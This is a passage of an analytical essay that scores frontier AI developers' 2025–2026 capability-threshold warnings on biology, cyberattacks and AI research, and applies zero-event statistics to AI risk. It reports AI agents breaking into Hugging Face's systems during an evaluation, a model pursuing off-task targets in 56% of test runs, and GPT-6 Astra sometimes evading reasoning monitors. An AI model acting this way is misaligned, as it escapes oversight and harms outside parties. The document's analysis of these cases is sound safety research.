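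Anthropic added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and its uncertainty weakened that argument.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own. It publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. The current version of the policy (2026) still contains capability thresholds, but Anthropic says there that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed one.

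Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. It revised the threshold for automated AI research in both April and July, and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

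This is one of the most precise thresholds the three developers have published, but applying it still takes judgement. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would normally progress, then decide whether the acceleration was caused by automation or by something else, such as more staff or computing power.

### Acting on proof or on doubt

OpenAI applied two standards of proof to Astra. In August it acted because it could not rule out the capability, and in September it concluded that the model had it. An invented example of 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous capability, illustrates the difference. The event here is that a model has the capability, whether or not any harm follows.

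| Test evidence | Models with the capability | Models without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 9 | 23 |
| Weak | 1 | 56 |

A developer that acts only on strong evidence catches 10 of the 20 capable models (50%) and has one false alarm among the other 80 (about 1%). If it also acts on ambiguous evidence, it catches 19 capable models (95%) but has 24 false alarms (30%), and the share of its warnings that are right falls from 91% to 44%. Acting on ambiguous evidence therefore catches nine more capable models and adds 23 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a capable model is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

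The two standards also create different incentives. If a developer has to act only when tests show a capability, it can avoid acting by testing poorly. If it has to act whenever it can't rule the capability out, poor testing means it has to act more often, which gives it a reason to improve its tests.

But the cautious standard stops being useful when nearly every new model gives ambiguous results. If all 100 models in the example were in the middle row, a developer following this standard would act on every one. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both be 100%, so warnings would not help the developer identify the dangerous models. Anthropic's quick biology tests had come close to this point.

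Something similar happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so this precaution no longer depended on a difficult judgement about each model.

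Google includes uncertainty in its definition of one threshold. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when, given its abilities and without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model is at this level therefore depends partly on what the testers know, and better evidence could move it back below the threshold without any change to the model.

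OpenAI combined the two standards in the graded approach described in the last section. Its framework requires work on safeguards to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. In August, doubt about Astra was enough for OpenAI to tighten security and pause some internal work, but it made the formal finding only after it had more evidence.

### Do the thresholds have numbers?

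*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

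| What they assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds described in words | Highest score 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta); Google DeepMind 25% |
| Capability thresholds with numbers | 8 of 12 companies at 10% or below |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| Framework as a whole | From 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |

A score of 10% means that a framework barely mentions the subject. Most companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. The main exception was OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which refers to making progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No framework had a numerical target for safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeeding.

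Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis, the part that includes thresholds. This was the lowest score of any part, which suggests that the industry lacks good methods for setting thresholds and that companies could not fix this just by copying one another.

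These scores measure what the companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. For example, OpenAI has numerical thresholds for its automated tests but doesn't list them in its framework. The scoring also involved judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study is partly out of date, because it covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and came before Google added tracked levels. OpenAI's framework is still the one the study scored.

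Even a numerical threshold would not show how often a developer's warnings are right. OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the hit rate, or the share of real dangerous capabilities that trigger a warning. OpenAI's framework gives no figure for either, and Google's and Anthropic's frameworks don't give error rates for their thresholds.

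An alert threshold warns that a model may reach the capability threshold, so developers could start measuring the errors of these warnings without waiting for a catastrophe. Google could publish how many alerts it has had, how many of those models or their successors went on to reach the capability threshold, and whether any model reached it without an alert. But Google would be judging its own warnings, whereas the recessions that Sahm's indicator is meant to signal are dated by a committee she doesn't run.

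## What followed when AI models reached these thresholds?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave four well-documented warnings that a model had reached a capability threshold, or might have. Two were about biological weapons and two about cyberattacks. Scoring them the way an economist scores a recession indicator requires first deciding which event they warned of.

A warning could be scored on whether the model had the capability or on whether severe harm followed. These need separate scores, because a developer can be right about a model's abilities and see no harm, especially if it adds safeguards. Scoring harm also requires a time limit. Edison allowed 24 months for a currency crisis to follow a signal, and that much time has not yet passed since any of the four warnings. No AI catastrophe has followed any of them so far.

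### Two precautionary warnings about biology

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic gave the first warning on May 22, 2025. The company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had acknowledged that a near-future model might.

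The safeguards covered misuse and theft. Filters checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic accepted that the filters would occasionally block legitimate questions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company time to notice.

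Anthropic also planned to keep testing, and said it might remove the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold. Such a finding would have confirmed a false alarm. Instead, nine months later, the company described the "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not tell whether some of its models had crossed a threshold.

On July 17, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs for a user. The model prompted OpenAI's first warning about biology. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had classified the model as High for biological risk, but OpenAI said only that it was treating the model as High as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

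Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports mixed test results for ChatGPT agent. On one biology benchmark, it got four out of ten questions right, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model, o3. The two performed about equally on some other benchmarks. If ChatGPT agent had one attempt at each question, the 95% confidence interval for its score is roughly 12% to 74%, which includes o3's 15%.

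Later events haven't settled whether this warning was right. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for the same reason and with the same caveat, and by February 2026 it was doing the same for its recent models in general. Astra, released in September 2026, scored 48% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. This was above the indicative threshold OpenAI had set at 36.4%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert in a group of 12 with PhDs. Astra's result is better evidence of the capability than ChatGPT agent's results were, but it concerns a much later model, and answering questions is still only a proxy for helping a novice in a laboratory.

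### Two warnings about cyberattacks

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged the model to be below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On February 5, 2026, it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI again explained, in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence and was acting because it could not rule the capability out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" without mentioning that caveat.

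OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with automated monitoring and a "trusted access" programme for its advanced capabilities. By August it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High without repeating the caveat. In September it retired two of its tests for the High level because they had become too easy. The November forecast therefore appears to have been correct, with a lead time of 11 weeks to nine months, depending on which model first had the capability. Nobody has confirmed whether GPT-5.3-Codex had it.

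Astra is the only one of the four cases in which later evidence confirmed the warning. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level on August 7, 2026, and concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached it. The threshold requires a model to work without human intervention, so the details of the expert-led tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) matter for the score. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed a person to notice the problem and set the new goal, but did the rest of the work itself.

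Irregular, an outside security lab, had less conclusive results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Seven failures don't show that a model can't solve challenges this hard, because a model with a one-in-three chance on each would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

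More evidence arrived on December 1. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, even though the test contained no planted flaw. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute considered that this supported OpenAI's Critical rating, so an outside evaluator has now backed the developer's judgement that Astra had the capability. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how Astra would do against a company actively defending its network.

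### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

OpenAI had already paused some training before the Critical warning in August. The pause was a response to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The warning came soon afterwards and led to further restrictions.

| What OpenAI held back | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
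| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | To set higher safety and security standards for training | Longer than two weeks; a large run restarted on August 28 |
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Possible Critical capability | From August 7 until the work complied |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | OpenAI gave no separate reason | Still on hold on September 1 |

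Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and having its attempts graded. OpenAI kept working on Astra throughout, continuing smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra for defensive tasks only, such as checking code for security problems, and blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters were meant to catch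 what the model failed to refuse.

OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. These interruptions, like the delay, are a downside of acting on the warning.

As a safeguard, OpenAI monitors the reasoning that Astra writes out as it works, and can stop a task if the reasoning or the actions look unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, and OpenAI was relying on that more than on the monitors.

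### Did the warnings cover the harms of 2026?

In the weeks before the August announcement, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

Counting the High rating from February as a warning of this incident would be generous. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, but the incident also depended on how the model behaved and how well the test environment contained it. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the evaluation, and later found in tests that the safeguards it used for customers would probably have prevented the break-in. The harm was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.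 An analyst who counted smaller harms would call the incident a missed case.

Other developers had similar trouble. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. A higher capability threshold would not have helped much if modest abilities were enough.

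OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after targets outside its assigned task in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The test might have given a warning if it had existed in the spring. But OpenAI designed it around that single incident, so the fact that it flagged the older model is only weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of incident.

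The other harm was a rise in attacks by people using AI. Officials' accounts of it changed within a few weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What officials reported |
|---|---|
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months |
| September 22 | Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared |
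| November 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents; experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation |
| November 24 | The NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports the November 3 warning, and Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the later finding. Someone scoring the June warning on November 3 would have called it unfulfilled. Three weeks later, it appeared to have come true, with about three months' lead time. But the two November statements may refer to different things, because AI-assisted attacks could increase without a visible rise in attacks overall.

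Even the hit is uncertain, because attacks were already increasing before the warning. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the previous year's count. When attacks are already rising that fast, a forecast of more is likely to come true whether or not AI contributes. The NCSC also said the new attacks were easy to detect, so they may be overrepresented among the attacks that organisations noticed.

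OpenAI's warning about its own models may not have been a warning of these attacks. The NCSC blamed the spread of ready-made hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and the resellers provide access to developers' models without permission. One company's safeguards don't protect against misuse of another company's open model, and resold access at least partly defeats identity checks. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new. The attacks became faster and cheaper, which doesn't require the Critical-level ability to find unknown flaws.

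A developer's warning could still predict what open models will do later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open model scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months before. If that gap was constant, abilities like those of GPT-5.3-Codex in February would have reached open models in August or early September, just before or as the rise began. The match is suggestive, but it is a single case, and a matching interval is easy to find once both dates are known. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) gave a more direct reason to expect the rise, reporting in July that open models were catching up and that criminals were selling models with their safeguards removed.

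If the same gap holds, then in March or early April 2027 open models would reach abilities like those Astra had at its release. Nobody has adjusted this prediction to match the outcome.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

For AI research, the dispute is about whether the event has started. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. A month earlier, OpenAI had placed Astra below its High level for self-improvement. Astra scored 78%, below the company's indicative threshold, on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

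In November, METR's researchers found a figure that seems to point the other way. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used data that OpenAI had published on 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each small piece of text, let *p* be the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Then

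loss = −average of ln(*p*).

A model that always predicted the next piece with certainty would have a loss of 0. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. From 2022 until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

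The steeper line covers only about nine months. Cotra and colleagues also picked the break date that best fit the data, which makes it easier to find a break somewhere. The fit has at least four adjustable quantities (two slopes, a starting level and a break date) for at most 13 points. A sevenfold change is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but its exact size is uncertain.

Google's finding and METR's could both be right, because Google assessed its whole research process, while METR's finding concerns loss, which measures one result of OpenAI's. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Broader indices of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on December 5 that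 this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output to improve their answers.

The choice of measure could decide whether a developer declares a threshold reached. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. A sevenfold speed-up would be well past that threshold if loss were the measure, while Google's finding would be far below it.

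The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration, and automation is only one candidate. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, around March 2026. On this account, people did the research, and the timing of the release made it look like an acceleration. nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts begun in 2024. On a broad capability index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to cause the first speed-up, so if AI assistance caused the second, the two must have had different causes. Large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted at different times, could explain both.

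If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster. Another year of data would probably distinguish these explanations, but a developer that waited for it would lose most of the lead time.

Direct evidence from inside the companies is hard to get and interpret. METR examined Anthropic's research in October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is sceptical of the public forecasts. Benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability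 were 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed in its.

### Scoring the record

Later evidence has confirmed one of the four warnings about models and left three unresolved, so between 25% and 100% of the warnings were right about the capability. The three unresolved warnings followed the same cautious standard, under which a developer acts when it can't rule a capability out. It would therefore not be surprising, or a serious failure, if some of them were wrong.

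The hit rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how many models had a capability but prompted no warning. Developers cleared several models in this period. OpenAI, for example, ran four tests on Astra for the Critical level in biology, and it fell short of the preliminary threshold on each. Its closest score was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. Astra's result counts as a quiet period if the tests were right and a missed case if they were wrong, and only later testing could show which. Looking only at warnings would leave out such cases, just as looking only at recessions leaves out false alarms.

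None of the four warnings can be scored on harm, because the developers added safeguards. For the last two cyber cases, the harm column in the table below counts smaller harms, since there would otherwise be nothing to score.

| Case | Was the capability present? | Did harm follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Impossible to score | Impossible to score | Anthropic never established that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with safeguards |
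| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | Impossible to score | Impossible to score | The tests were mixed, and stronger results from later models don't settle it |
| Forecast of High in cybersecurity, November 2025 | Hit | Impossible to score | OpenAI assessed a model as High within nine months; the forecast was about ability only |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026 | Impossible to score | Impossible to score | OpenAI acted without definitive evidence and has not published any since |
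| Astra, cybersecurity, August 2026 | Hit | Impossible to score | OpenAI confirmed the capability in 25 days and an outside evaluator agreed; safeguards limited its use |
| Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | Impossible to score | Missed case | The thresholds measured ability and gave no warning that agents might leave a test |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 | Impossible to score | Missed case | Attackers used open models and resold access, which one developer's thresholds don't cover; the Five Eyes warning in June did better |
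| Speed of AI research, autumn 2026 | Impossible to score | Impossible to score | The measures disagree about whether research has sped up, and nobody has established the cause |

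## What can be learned when no catastrophe has happened yet?

Developers have given several warnings about dangerous capabilities, and no AI catastrophe has followed. Much of the economists' method requires at least one event.

When no catastrophe has happened, an indicator's hit rate is zero divided by zero, so nobody can estimate how often it would miss one. Better data on quiet periods won't help. The noise-to-signal ratio, Alessi and Detken's usefulness measure and the ROC curve all need a hit rate, so they can't be calculated either.

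An indicator's false-alarm rate can still be estimated in principle, because no period so far has contained a catastrophe. But a correct warning that led to good safeguards looks like a false alarm, so the count is reliable only for warnings that nobody acted on. A low false-alarm rate is also not enough to make an indicator useful, since one that never gives a warning has no false alarms. If an indicator has a 10% false-alarm rate and a 100% hit rate, a warning multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. If both rates are 10%, a warning leaves the odds unchanged. A record without catastrophes is equally consistent with either hit rate.

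### Zero events in *n* trials

A clean record still puts a limit on how large the risk can be. If each trial has the same probability *p* of the event and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Any higher probability would have made a clean record this long a surprise. For ten trials the bound is 26%. Surgeons face this problem when they report a series of operations without a complication, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to them, 3/*n*, for more than 30 patients. (The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996.)

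Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, gives a best guess instead of an upper limit. After *n* trials without the event, the estimated probability that it happens on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | 3/*n* | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.033% |

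*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the last three of these trial numbers as the ones needed to bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

Laplace's rule assumes that before the first trial, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Statisticians also regard other starting assumptions as neutral, and the choice strongly affects the result when the data contain no events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) found that after ten trials without an event, these assumptions give 95% upper limits from almost zero to 23.8%. The paper favors starting from existing knowledge. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 1.8%. An analyst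 who starts from the old agent's reaction rate of 0.15% gets a limit of 0.11%, but AI catastrophes have no comparable earlier rate to start from.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious estimate can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Using the upper limit for the false-alarm rate, 3/13,000, gives less than a 2% chance that she had it, while the authors' best estimate gives 5%. Similarly, if an AI indicator has given no warnings for years, an analyst who assumes the worst about its false-alarm rate could take its first warning less seriously.

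Even a long clean record supports only a short forecast. The bound for at least one event in the next *m* trials is

1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*).

If the future period is as long as the past one, *m* equals *n* and the bound is 95%, whatever their length. Laplace's assumption gives just under 50%. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aviation deals with this in stages. An aircraft might make only a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million times. Regulators therefore need enough confidence for only the first six months of flights by a small fleet. Those flights then support a forecast for the next six months with a larger fleet. The method also relies on prior confidence that the software may contain no faults, based on how engineers built and checked it.

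### Why successive AI models are not repeated trials

All these formulas assume that *p* stays the same. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on software safety, nearly 500,000 hours without a failure can give 99% confidence that a program will run for another 100,000 without failing, but only if the software and its operating conditions stay exactly the same. AI developers release new models because these can do things the old ones couldn't, so *p* may not stay the same from one model to the next.

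Failures by weaker models put no limit on what a new model can do, as results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Five models failed to finish it in about 35 attempts between them at the largest computing budget. Treating those attempts as repeated trials gives an upper bound of 8% on the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Claude Mythos Preview then finished the test in 3 of its 10 attempts. If the true rate had been 8%, the chance of three or more successes would have been only about 4%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump between two OpenAI models, from 17% to 39% on hard hacking challenges and from 14% to 63% on easy ones.

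Counting years instead of models doesn't help, because the answer depends on when the count starts. The four years since ChatGPT's release, with no AI catastrophe, give an upper bound of 53% a year. Starting in 1956, when researchers founded the field, gives 70 years without a catastrophe and a bound of 4%, but most of those years provide no evidence about today's models. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes the same objection to counting deaths caused by AI so far. That count would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but only for current technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

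An earlier system's safety record can be evidence about a new system if there is good reason to think the new one is no less safe. For self-driving cars, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), miles without a fatality in one version count fully towards the next only if the assessor is certain that the next is at least as safe. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 90% confidence in that assumption meant that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one. An AI developer whose new model is much better at hacking can't start from 90% confidence that it is no more dangerous than its predecessor.

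Repeated tests of a single model are closer to what the formulas require, but how much risk a run of failures rules out depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start an AI agent just before each milestone, and it fails all ten attempts at each one. The paper then estimates how many attempts the agent could make in the real world before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress.

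The gap is so large because an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, spread over any number of attempts. Suppose it has a 10% chance at each milestone and makes 100 attempts. Its chance of finishing is below 1% if it has to start again after every failure, and above 99% if it doesn't. Both results also assume that the agent does no better in the real world than it did from the testers' starting points, and the test provides no way to check this.

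### The anthropic shadow

Every observer will find a past without a catastrophe that killed everyone, because such an event would leave nobody to record it. A clean record may therefore be weak evidence that the risk is low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate the risk of such events for this reason.

Their model has two quantities, the probability *P* of a catastrophe in some past period and the probability *Q* that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

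*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If a supervolcano had a 50% chance of erupting and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, survivors would have a 1/11, or 9%, chance of finding an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to cause extinction, nobody should have any confidence in probability estimates based on history.

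Thomas (2024) replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this argument leaves out half of the evidence. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 calm planets each have a 10% chance. On both kinds, life survives one eruption in ten.

| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, life survives | 50 | 10 |
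| Eruption, life ends | 450 | 90 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on dangerous planets see few eruptions: only 50 of the 550 dangerous planets with survivors have had one. But survivors don't know which kind of planet they live on, and fewer dangerous planets than calm ones have survivors (550, compared with 910), so being alive is evidence of living on a calm planet. The two effects cancel, so someone who finds no past eruption should put the odds at 900 to 500 in favour of a calm planet, the same odds they would get by ignoring the effect of survival on what they can observe.

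Thomas imagines two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who both study Earth's geological record. A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing, but Jill could have observed it. Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion about the risk because they know the same facts about Earth's past. Jill has no reason to correct for an anthropic shadow, so on this argument Jack has none either.

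The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Someone who takes survival as given has to compare 500 in 550 (91%) with 900 in 910 (99%), so a quiet past is almost no evidence about which kind of planet it is. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, but concedes that how to reason from one's own existence is controversial. Thomas's argument seems better, because although Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption, that doesn't change what he did see.

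The dispute makes no difference for most AI harms, because when nearly everyone survives an event, *Q* is close to 1 and the correction disappears. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, and billions of people would be left to record such a disaster. The argument could matter only for human extinction, or a collapse so complete that nobody kept records, whether caused by an engineered pandemic or by AI systems that escaped human control. Even then, it could only weaken the evidence from a clean record, and four years without a catastrophe are already weak evidence. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids, and noted that we can generally learn little from deep history about the hazards people create.

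### Which of the economists' lessons carry over?

The answer depends on whether a warning is about a model's capability, which testers can check, or about a catastrophe.

| Lesson | Warnings about a capability | Warnings of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule in advance | Whole | Whole |
| Score it in real time | Whole | Not until one happens |
| Count the rules tried | Whole | In part |
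| Hold cases back | In part | Not at all |
| Set the threshold by cost | In part | In part |

Testers can fix the rule in advance without any past catastrophes to learn from. The guarantee that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues offer holds only if testers choose the milestones, the number of attempts and the pass mark before seeing any results, so it does not cover a developer that keeps changing the test until the result looks clean.

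Real-time scoring works well for forecasts of capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, and newer models had overtaken the earlier projections by May. Errors in forecasts of catastrophe don't show up this quickly. Four years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 96% if the true risk were 1% a year and 99.6% if it were 0.1%, so nobody could tell from those years which forecast was right.

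No AI indicator has a record of predicting catastrophes yet, but after a first catastrophe, the significance of a correct warning will depend on how many indicators were tried. Suppose people are watching 50 indicators, and each gives a warning 10% of the time by chance. On average, five of them will be giving a warning on the day of the catastrophe, and their inventors will appear to have predicted it. A dated list of all 50, made beforehand, would let people see that about five warnings were expected by chance.

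When no catastrophe has happened, there are no past cases to hold back for testing an indicator. Developers can keep test questions out of a model's training data, as OpenAI tried to do with its new browser test for Astra. This helps them measure the capability accurately, but it doesn't test whether the capability leads to harm.

Setting the cost-loss threshold requires no past events, but comparing the risk with it is harder. In the running example, it would take 149 years without a catastrophe, all with the same risk, to bring the upper bound on that risk below the 2% threshold.

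### Acting without a record

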